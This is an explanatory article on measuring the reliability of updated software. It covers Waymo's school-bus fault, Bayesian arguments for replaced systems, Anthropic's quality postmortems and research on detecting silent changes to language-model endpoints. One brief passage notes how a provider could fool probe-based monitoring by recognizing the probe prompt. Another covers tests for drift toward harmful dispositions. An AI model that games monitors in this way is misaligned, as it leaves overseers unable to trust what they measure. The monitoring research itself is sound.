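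Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault but no collisions. Its crash statistics were no help in finding the fault because they don't count cars that pass a bus without hitting anyone. The share of stopped buses that its cars passed would have been much more useful. Cars can have a perfect crash record despite dangerous behavior if the behavior is recent and no child happens to have been hit.

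Education Week (2026) reported in January that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 violations, and that they had continued after the update meant to end them. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus before any other vehicle did. The US National Transportation Safety Board reports in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that the car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

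That case suggests Waymo could have fixed the original fault and still had cars passing buses for a different reason. An update to the driving software won't necessarily prevent a mistake by a remote assistant, although the company is responsible for both.

In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix was adequate, because most of the cases it had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix may still have made cases less frequent. The faulty release was on most cars for only about two months, whereas the new inquiry opened almost a year after the fix. If there had been ten cases before the fix and fifteen after it, for example, the monthly rate would have fallen by about three quarters. The real numbers are not public.

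Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and notes that opening an inquiry is not a finding that the fix failed. The lack of citations is encouraging but far from conclusive, because schools were closed for part of that time and a citation requires someone to record the violation. The earliest known case, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation. The evidence so far suggests that the November update was incomplete and that later changes may have helped.

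Some other weaknesses persist unnoticed through years of good results. In 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles over how they handled flooded roads, including software going back to March 2022 (Waymo, 2026). Floods are rare enough that millions of safe miles on dry streets can hide such a problem.

### What to do with the old miles

The simplest cautious policy is to restart the count of miles from zero after each update. This avoids giving new software credit for what old software did, but it treats a car with a small correction as a completely new car. A company that updates often would never build up enough miles to draw any conclusions about rare crashes.

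Waymo's published comparison instead pools all the miles. Pooling measures the technology's overall effect, but it can hide a bad release. Suppose a new release has serious crashes ten times as often as Waymo's average. Over its first 10 million miles, it would have about one such crash. The pooled record would then show four serious crashes in 281 million miles, still about 93% fewer than human drivers would have had.

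A compromise is to carry over part of the old record on a stated assumption, usually that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what conclusions that assumption can support. They considered systems such as the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, whose reliability depends on the chance of failing each time it has to act.

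Before any tests, an ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior, which is a full set of probabilities for how reliable the system might be. Engineers can rarely justify so much detail about new software. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements they can defend, such as "we are 90% sure that the new version is no worse". Of all the priors that fit those statements, it then uses the one that gives the worst result.

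Suppose the old system is known to fail once in 1,000 times, and engineers are 90% confident that its replacement is no worse. In the worst case, the replacement is exactly as good as the old system if they are right. If they are wrong, it fails every time, because they have said nothing about how bad it might be. The chance of failure is then

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.1009

A 10% doubt about the improvement has made the worst-case chance of failure about a hundred times higher. This seems far too pessimistic for a small update, but a few tests remove most of the pessimism, because a system that always fails can't pass even one. The table shows the worst-case chance of failure after the new system has passed a number of tests in a row. It also includes a 1% doubt about whether the old system failed as rarely as once in 1,000 times.

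| Confidence that the new system is no worse | No tests | 10 tests | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.111 | 0.0051 | 0.00104 | 0.0010 |
| 99% | 0.021 | 0.0017 | 0.00101 | 0.0010 |
| 100% | 0.011 | 0.0014 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

The tests must resemble the situations the system will face in use. For a self-driving car, each encounter with a stopped school bus can reasonably count as one test. Ten encounters handled correctly after an update would be better evidence of how the car behaves around stopped school buses than a million miles driven without meeting one.

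The results in the table never fall below 0.001, however many tests the system passes, because "no worse" includes a new system that is exactly as good as the old one, and the engineers have not said that the old one might be better than 0.001. If they can also justify a 50% chance that the old system has no faults, 10,000 clean tests lower the result in the 90% row to 0.000037. The value of an old record therefore depends partly on what else people know about the old system.

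Carrying over a record can require more testing than starting again. In one example, Littlewood and colleagues describe the old system's reliability by a probability distribution with an average failure rate of about one in 1,000. With 90% confidence that the new system is no worse, their method needs 100,000 failure-free tests to support a failure rate of 0.000114. The failure-free formula needs 40,394 to support the same rate at 99% confidence. If the engineers are certain that the new system is no worse, 100,000 tests support a rate of 0.0000263, for which the formula needs 175,000. The comparison is rough, because the conservative method gives a worst-case average and the formula gives a limit at a chosen level of confidence, but it shows that weak confidence that the new system is no worse may not save any testing.

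Littlewood and colleagues show that treating the new system as if it were the old one, then updating on new test results, is too optimistic, though it may seem cautious to engineers who are certain the system has improved. The change might have turned some very bad possibilities into moderately bad ones. A moderately bad system is more likely than a very bad one to pass a long series of tests, so passing is weaker evidence that the system is good. In the example just given, treating the new system as the old one gives an estimated failure rate of 0.0000089 after 100,000 clean tests, about a third of the worst case.

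The difficult part is deciding how confident to be at the start. Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which anyone has put a number on this belief. They also warn that a new component can be better by its own specification and still make the whole system worse. Waymo's August release may be an example, since the fault came from how new predictions interacted with an older feature. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation before the change* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) has since extended this reasoning to self-driving cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher who has worked on such methods writes that strong claims remain hard to prove. Confidence after a period of safe driving still depends heavily on how much confidence people could justify beforehand.

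### Proven in use

Safety standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic and software-based safety systems, let engineers use a component's history as evidence that it is safe. This "proven in use" argument requires records of a specific version of the component working under conditions close enough to those of its next use. If the component or the conditions change, the engineers have to show that the difference doesn't matter.

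In the failure-free formula, the distance n counts as evidence only if every mile had the same chance of failure F as the miles to come. An update or a new environment can change F. Suppose a component has worked 100,000 times without failing, but only 100 of those were in snow. At 95% confidence, the record supports a failure rate below 0.003% in ordinary weather, but only below 3% in snow. Waymo says that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so its 271.3 million miles provide almost no evidence of how its cars would perform in a Minnesota winter.

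Littlewood and colleagues mention a case in which engineers reused part of the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance system in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new rocket would be no more demanding. The software had a good record and had not changed, but Ariane 5 reached higher horizontal speeds early in its flight than the software could handle. The first Ariane 5 was lost in 1996, less than a minute after launch.

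Some rules require only that a new version be comparable to the old one. French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before, and the US regulator of medical devices has a simplified approval process for devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. These rules are practical because few companies could prove safety from scratch after every change. But how well they protect people depends on how reliably anyone can tell that two versions are equivalent, and the calculation above shows how much a 10% doubt about that matters before any testing.

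Even a component that hasn't changed, and is still used in the same way, may not have enough history to show that it is reliable. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 itself recognizes how difficult it is to show extremely high reliability by statistical testing.

### Checking a release before every car gets it

Companies can learn about a new release before it has driven millions of miles. They commonly run regression tests, which repeat old tests on the new version to see whether anything that used to work has stopped working. These tests are cheap and good at catching the return of a known fault, but they can miss a fault that nobody thought to look for. For example, a test that ends as soon as the car stops for a school bus would not catch a car that drives on five seconds later.

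Simulation can put the software through far more situations than a test track. Waymo reports that when it reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them in the role of the driver who started the crash, and 82% in the role of the other driver. This is useful evidence about fatal crashes, which are too rare on the road to compare. But the results depend on how realistically the simulated people and vehicles respond, and on which situations the engineers include. A simulation of the car alone would also have missed the January case in Austin, where a remote assistant gave the wrong answer.

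A staged release gives the new version to a few cars first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. This tests the software in real traffic and limits the harm from any fault. The more miles a stage covers, the rarer the faults it is likely to find. If a fault causes a violation once per million miles, a first stage of 200,000 miles has only an 18% chance of including one. By the same formula as before, a 95% chance would take 3 million miles. Waymo's August release took about four weeks to reach most cars, and the earliest known school bus case came after that.

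A stage without failures is also too weak to justify doubling the distance unless people have other reasons to trust the release. Under Laplace's starting assumption, in which every chance of success is equally likely, a system that has completed n tasks without a failure has a chance of (n + 1)/(2n + 1) of completing another n without one. That is about one half, however large n is. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a way to expand a fleet while keeping the risk at each stage acceptable. Any such plan still uses public roads to look for the remaining faults, so the other checks have to come first.

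When a fault appears only in certain conditions, a company can keep its cars out of those conditions until it has fixed the problem. Waymo did this in 2026, when it restricted freeway driving because of problems around construction zones. According to Waymo (2026), it began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. Waymo could not have built up much of a driverless record on freeways in nine days, so it presumably relied mainly on tests and simulation. School districts in Austin and Atlanta had asked for a similar restriction, with no Waymo rides while children were travelling to and from school. The remote assistant in Michigan gave the wrong answer during those hours, at 7:55 on a Monday morning, as children were boarding the bus.

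## Language models that change behind an unchanged name

People who use a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, often don't know which version is producing their answers, whereas Waymo knows which release each of its cars is running. The model runs on a provider's computers, and other software reaches it through an address called an endpoint. The provider can alter the model, or the machines and programs that run it, without changing the model's name at that endpoint. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51% in the June version.

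Many providers also offer frozen models, such as dated snapshots, which customers expect to stay the same. Using a name without a date is riskier. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) repeatedly had four GPT models predict an electrical property of materials from their chemical formulas over 18 months. GPT-4o's error differed from its average by as much as 43%, which the researchers traced to a change at the endpoint on 20 November 2024. The other three models varied by 9% to 19%.

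People usually use a model through a harness, the software around it that sets its instructions, memory, tools and level of effort. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two unusually detailed accounts of faults that reduced quality. The 2025 faults were in the systems that run the models, and the 2026 faults were in the harness.

### Three faults in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problem to three overlapping faults.

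The first began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing servers for texts of up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and some ordinary requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to those servers by mistake. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Some had many more, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. Anthropic began installing a fix on 4 September.

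The second fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic installed on some servers on 25 August. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

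The third fault was the hardest to diagnose. Before a model produces each token, it assigns a probability to every possible token, and software then picks from the most probable ones. Anthropic used a shortcut to find these candidates quickly. In December 2024 its engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes went missing, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper error in the shortcut, which sometimes returned completely wrong tokens, but only with certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. The fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

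Anthropic normally tests a change with benchmarks and spot checks, and releases it to a small group of users first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An average can also hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a request has a 90% chance of a good answer on the right server and a 70% chance on the wrong one. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall success rate falls only from 90% to 89.84%. A benchmark of 1,000 questions couldn't detect so small a drop, because its typical random error is about one percentage point. Even if 16% of requests went to the wrong server, the overall rate would be 86.8%, but a user whose whole conversation went there would get good answers only 70% of the time.

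Users' complaints were the main evidence that something was wrong. They were hard to interpret at first because complaints vary from week to week and can rise just because people come to expect more. By late August they were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to investigate. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, particularly if the user had not submitted them as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change. Later, reports about Opus 3 led Anthropic to reverse the third fault for that model on 12 September, eight days after doing so for Haiku.

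Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact method and added a test for unexpected characters. It also developed tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. Testing those systems is probably the most useful change, because a benchmark run on a correctly configured server can't detect that customers' requests are going to a different server.

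### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

The following spring, users complained about Claude Code for weeks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three separate causes, all of them in the harness:

| Change | In effect (2026) | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
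| Limit on the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

They also affected two related products, but not the service through which other companies' software reaches the models directly.

The effort setting controls how long a model reasons before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen, so Anthropic changed the default to medium. It knew from its tests that medium effort was slightly worse but much faster on most tasks, and it misjudged how much users would mind the drop in quality. Users could switch back, and Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most stayed on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default.

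The second change was meant to save money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in its context, the text the model uses to produce its next output. If someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the harness was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, but it continued deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept editing files without a record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Some also seemed to reach their usage limits sooner, because the system could no longer reuse text it had already processed.

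This fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It arose only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Its engineers later had Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 review the faulty code along with related code, and only Opus 4.7 found the error.

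Anthropic made the third change because Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. A new instruction told the models to write at most 25 words between uses of tools, and at most 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from its instructions to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

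Because the changes affected different people at different times, they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made it possible to find the causes. But users could see only the symptoms. bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team, replied to one user's detailed analysis by explaining that a recent change hid the model's reasoning from the screen without affecting the reasoning itself. To users, a harness that hides reasoning can look much the same as one that deletes it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, concluded that the complaints were based on real problems even though the models were not to blame.

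Anthropic now tests every change to Claude Code's instructions more widely on each model, and says it will gradually introduce any change that might reduce quality. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact version the public gets. Staff experience with a different version is weak evidence about the public one, for the same reason that a "proven in use" argument needs records of a specific version.

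Both accounts are candid, but they come from the company responsible, and customers can't check whether the lists of faults are complete. Several research groups have therefore developed ways to detect changes from outside.

### Tracking changes with a one-letter prompt

Checking for changes by running a benchmark on the model every day is expensive. One project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) developed a much cheaper method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. It uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. About 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on the marketplace OpenRouter return these probabilities on request. Endpoints report them as logarithms, so a probability of 0.61 appears as about −0.50.

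The method has five steps:

1. Send the endpoint the single letter "x", and ask for one token of output along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens.
2. Repeat the request several times, because the numbers vary slightly even when nothing has changed. Requests that arrive together can affect each other's results, and successive requests may go to different machines.
3. Do the same at a later time.
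4. For each token, average its log probability in the earlier responses and in the later ones. If a token is missing from one response, use the lowest value in that response.
5. Find the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.

With k tokens, the result is

S = (1/k) × Σ |earlier average − later average|

Suppose there are only two tokens. The averages were −0.50 and −1.20 at first, and are now −0.62 and −1.02. The differences are 0.12 and 0.18, so S is 0.15.

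A permutation test then assesses whether 0.15 is more than ordinary variation would produce. It mixes the earlier and later responses, divides them at random into two equal groups and calculates S again. The test repeats this many times, and the p-value is the proportion of divisions that give an S of at least 0.15. If only 3 in 1,000 do, a difference this large would be very unusual for an unchanged endpoint.

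A single letter can reveal a change in, say, how a model answers medical questions, because further training usually alters all of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The probabilities of what the model writes after "x" then shift too. In Chauvin's tests, a prompt of 33 tokens was only about 1% better than the single letter.

To measure accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They trained some further on real conversations, deleted weights from others and added random noise to the rest. The accuracy figure below is the chance that a method scores a comparison of the original with an altered model higher than a comparison of the original with itself, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One rival method compares test scores on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The other, Model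 Equality Testing, compares 50-token answers to 25 prompts.

| Method | Accuracy (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The difference in cost is very large. Log-probability tracking's overall lead in accuracy over the algebra questions is less certain, since the intervals overlap, but it was clearly better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected a change when about one weight in 1,000 was missing. The algebra test did so only when about one in 16 was missing, and Model Equality Testing only when half were. Log-probability tracking could also detect a single step of further training, although all three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a popular technique that alters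 the weights much less.

Chauvin and colleagues then sent hourly requests to 189 real endpoints for more than four months. Hourly testing at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 438 false alarms a year for an endpoint that never changed, so they set a much stricter rule. They compared each day's 24 responses with the previous day's and flagged a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above 1.0. An S of 1.0 means that probabilities shifted by a factor of about 2.7 on average.

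This rule flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. The true number is probably higher, because the rule would have missed the small changes that the method could detect in the laboratory. But nobody has confirmed the 37. The researchers say they contacted four providers, of which two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

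Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37, which shows that published weights don't guarantee a stable service. Even if the weights stay the same, the company running the model can change the software, the hardware or the numerical precision. The count doesn't show that open-weight models change more often than others, because most of the endpoints belonged to companies that host them.

A provider could also evade the test by recognizing the one-letter prompt and always giving it the same response. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for some models on OpenRouter. Whatever the reason for the rule, it makes this kind of monitoring more expensive.

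### Tests that need only the answers

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities, so outsiders have to detect changes from the answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to do this with few tokens, using what they call border inputs, which are prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied.

Users can often set a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software should always choose the most probable token. When two tokens are tied, tiny numerical fluctuations determine which one it chooses, so the result can vary between runs of the same prompt. Even a very small change to the model tends to break the tie, and then only one of the two appears.

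To find border inputs, the researchers send many random short prompts three times each and keep those whose first output token varies. They sample each of these 50 times as a reference. Each later check takes only 15 requests, three for each of five border inputs. If a prompt has two equally likely first tokens, its three responses will agree by chance a quarter of the time. Using several prompts helps a great deal because this will happen on all five only about once in 1,000 checks.

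This method reached an accuracy of 0.90 on altered versions of nine small models, at about $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model Equality Testing, also run at zero temperature, reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. In a trial on 53 commercial endpoints, with one check a day for 23 days, the border inputs revealed eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. Eight changes across 53 endpoints in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. But the two studies covered different endpoints and used different rules, so the higher rate doesn't show that providers were making changes more often.

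Behavioral fingerprints are a more expensive alternative. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, send 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and convert each answer into a list of numbers. For each prompt they then measure how far the new answers (Y) are from the old ones (X), after allowing for how much the answers in each group differ among themselves:

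2 × average distance(X, Y) − average distance(X, X′) − average distance(Y, Y′)

Here X′ and Y′ are other answers from the same groups as X and Y. The result is about zero if nothing has changed. The researchers add up the results for all the prompts, use a permutation test to get a p-value, and combine the evidence from successive fingerprints until it is strong enough to declare a change. As with the cumulative-sum chart, several weak signs can add up to an alarm.

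Leshin and colleagues tested the system by altering a model on their own server. The system detected a new model family, a new version, different software for running the model and lower numerical precision at the next fingerprint. It took 18 fingerprints, or about 18 hours, to detect a small reduction in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. They reported no false alarms in these tests, but ran few of them. In December 2025, after the system flagged a change at the provider Parasail, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers because a machine had failed.

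Border inputs are better for monitoring many endpoints cheaply. Their main drawback is that each endpoint needs its own, and may need new ones after a change. They also don't work if the provider hides the first part of the model's output. Fingerprints use the same prompts everywhere, so they can also be used to compare companies that claim to serve the same model. In November 2025, the developer's own endpoint for Kimi K2 was completely stable, while nearly every fingerprint from the provider DeepInfra was flagged as a change. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same set of altered models, so it isn't clear which is more sensitive.

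### Daily and weekly cycles in GPT-4o's scores

A model might perform worse when its provider's computers are busy, even if its version never changes. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for daily and weekly cycles in the performance of a dated snapshot of GPT-4o. They gave it the same physics question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, with a short gap in early October. The question, about batteries and bulbs, had four options, and the model earned a quarter of a point for each option it correctly selected or rejected.

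The average score over 6,930 answers was 0.632, with no upward or downward trend. Tschisgale and Wulff looked for cycles using Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of measurements into regular waves of different lengths. Six cycles stood out, lasting 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. The researchers calculated that together these accounted for 20% of the variation and for swings of up to 0.139 points.

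A simple daily cycle would appear at 24 hours, but nothing stood out there. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute this to a daily rhythm that changes over the week. Multiplying a daily wave by a weekly one produces waves with frequencies of 1 + 1/7 and 1 − 1/7 per day, or lengths of 21 and 28 hours. The 21-hour wave fits well, but 30.9 hours is some way from 28. The researchers treat the shorter waves as similar combinations of faster rhythms. So many combinations are possible that many wavelengths would be close to one of them.

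Tschisgale and Wulff suggest server load as the cause, but they had no data on load at OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, and they say their results don't establish a cause. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted open-weight models, found that requests were lowest at about 6 to 8 in the morning and highest at 3 to 4 in the afternoon. A provider could respond to heavy demand by using a cheaper, less precise version of the model. Load can also affect the output unintentionally, because the number of requests processed together slightly alters the calculations, though there is no obvious reason why this would make answers worse. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or the time of day, but that isn't evidence about OpenAI.

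The cycles may also be due to chance. The analysis covered about 87 frequencies, and each had a 5% chance of standing out even if there were no cycles. About four would therefore be expected to stand out by chance, compared with the six that did. If the frequencies were independent, six or more would stand out by chance about 27% of the time.

The size of the variation also points to chance. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten answers should have a variance of about

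0.260² / 10 = 0.0068

from randomness alone. The published figures imply that the actual variance of these averages was about 0.0069. This leaves very little variation for cycles to explain. The figure of 20% doesn't contradict this, because even in pure noise the strongest few of 87 frequencies will account for a noticeable share of the variation.

Chauvin's log-probability study tracked the same snapshot of GPT-4o from June to December 2025 and detected no change. This makes a major alteration to the model less likely, but it provides little evidence about daily cycles, because each comparison used 24-hour averages.

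A small cycle could still exist. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend repeating the experiment with other tasks, more frequent measurements and a model on a private server, where other customers' demand can't affect it. Another useful test would be to estimate the cycles from the first six weeks of data and see whether they predict the scores in the next six. Their advice to spread important measurements over a full week is sensible and often takes little extra effort, but the present evidence is too weak to justify avoiding a model at certain hours.

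### Telling change from harm

A test that detects a change doesn't show that the model has got worse. One change that Chauvin and colleagues flagged, at the provider Chutes, altered the text of the tokens but left their probabilities the same. They think it was probably a superficial change in how the system converts tokens into text.

The first edition of the 2023 comparison of GPT-4's versions tested their ability to identify primes using only prime numbers. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version "composite", whatever the number. This suggests that neither version could reliably tell primes from composites, and that the apparent collapse in accuracy came from testing only primes.

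Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers of their own, and the fall from 84% to 51% comes from that fairer test. The March version correctly identified about 70% of those composites. The critique's result differs largely because it left out composites with a factor below 30, which make up about 95% of the composites in the range tested. The March version could apparently spot many of these easy cases. The June version had also stopped working through the problem when asked to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. Anyone who kept using that prompt got less accurate answers, even if the model could still have done the task with a different one.

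Whether a change does harm also depends on how people use the model. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. According to the critique, the June version had begun to add ordinary text around its code. A programmer could delete the extra text in seconds, but software that ran the answers automatically would fail.

Measuring a loss of quality requires testing the model on many real tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 80% to 77%, a tester would need about 2,900 questions before the change and another 2,900 different ones after it. Asking the same questions both times reduces that number, but not to the handful of tokens that log-probability tracking needs.

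*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) runs about 100 everyday tasks on leading models once a day, for less than $50 a run. In its first trial, from 20 to 28 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to get worse within days, and on 29 July OpenAI reported that it had changed the model after release. The timing makes a real decline more plausible, but nine days of small tests can't establish it. With 100 tasks, a score of 80% has a typical random error of about four points, so it is unsurprising that the three best models often swapped places from one day to the next in August.

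*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a more rigorous test, designed to detect changes in harmful tendencies, such as a willingness to carry out dangerous requests. Kaplan first compared two sets of answers from the same model to check that the test found no difference. He then trained models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful, to see how large a change the test could detect. When the test detects no change, the results include how large a change it could have missed. Few reports of stable performance include that figure, and without it "no change" may only mean that the test was too small to detect one.

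Kaplan also found that the result can depend on whether a model reasons before answering. With reasoning on, one of his models gave answers that looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until more than three-quarters of its training material was harmful. With reasoning off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so a model that passed its tests may later behave differently even though its weights are the same.

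*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) argues that companies should decide in advance which changes would matter to them. A company whose software writes database code might require 95% of that code to pass a set of tests, every structured answer to have the right format and no answer to contain a security flaw. With separate requirements, a company is less likely to overlook a failure in one area because of an improvement in another. If a new version fails any requirement, the company reviews it before adopting it. This works well when the provider announces a new version and keeps the old one available. If the provider changes the model without notice, the company is already using the new version when it runs the tests, and can only adapt its prompts or switch to another model.

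### Faults that an endpoint test can miss

A test of an endpoint may not detect a fault that affects only a few requests. In early August 2025, when 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, a test that sent 24 independent requests in a day would have had about an 18% chance of having any of them misrouted. A test at the end of the month would have had a much better chance, but users were already complaining by then.

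In spring 2026, Claude Code was sending models requests with a lower effort setting, missing reasoning or a restrictive instruction. The endpoint was working and the models answered the requests they received normally, so someone who sent the letter "x" directly to the same models every hour would have found nothing unusual.

Even when the harness works properly, it can make a large difference to a model's performance. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared GPT models on programming tasks in two harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and a simple one that lets the model type commands. The models did better in Codex, by 4% for GPT-5.4 and 25% for GPT-5. A model's record in one harness may therefore be a poor guide to its performance in another harness, or in a new version of the same harness.

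People who depend on a product like Claude Code need to test the whole public version with its ordinary settings. Even then, a short test would have missed the deleted reasoning. To find it, a tester would have had to start a programming task, leave the session for more than an hour, then resume it and check the work that followed. They would also have needed to compare that work with work from an equally long session without the break, because agents can become less reliable as text accumulates even when the harness has no fault.

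## An AI job interviewer scored for five months

One company's AI agent interviews job applicants by voice and video. To test it, the company had people score recordings of real interviews instead of sending test prompts to the underlying models. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) analyzed 2,611 of the agent's interviews, which three reviewers had scored in 14 batches between late March and late August 2026.

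For each recording, a reviewer filled in a checklist covering nine areas, such as long pauses, frozen video and the structure of the conversation. The interview's score is the average across the nine areas. Scores here are in standard deviations, a measure of the typical spread among all the recordings. Reviewers also flagged critical failures and gave an overall impression from 1 to 10.

Zhang and Esposito assume that the agent has a level of reliability that nobody can observe directly. (They use "reliability" for this level of quality, rather than for a chance of success.) Each score mixes it with two other things:

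score = level of reliability − reviewer's severity + noise

Severity is how much lower a reviewer scores than reviewer A, the one person who worked on every batch. Noise is the effect on a score of anything peculiar to one interview, such as an applicant's bad connection. The agent's level also changes from week to week, partly because engineers change the agent and partly for reasons nobody can predict. Averaging scores over a few hundred interviews removes most of the noise but not the severity.

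### How a stricter reviewer hid an improvement

Reviewer B joined in May and scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A on the same batches. The interview date explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores. Adding the reviewer's identity raised that to 16.2%.

In the batch of 10 August, B scored 112 of the 260 interviews, which lowered the batch's average by

(112 / 260) × 0.79 = 0.34

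Between 9 May, before B had scored anything, and 10 August, the agent's raw average rose by only 0.13, but its level after correction for the reviewers rose by 0.48. From the first batch to 10 August, the corrected level rose by 0.53. The raw trend over the whole period was flat, at 0.002 per month, so a manager who followed the raw average would have concluded that months of engineering had not improved the agent.

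The correction is possible because A and B both worked on nine of the batches. Both reviewers scored the same agent within a batch, so subtracting one's average from the other's cancels the agent's level and leaves the difference in severity. If A had left when B arrived, scores would have dropped and nobody could have told whether the agent or the reviewer was responsible. Two reviewers who never shared a batch can still be compared if a third has shared batches with each of them.

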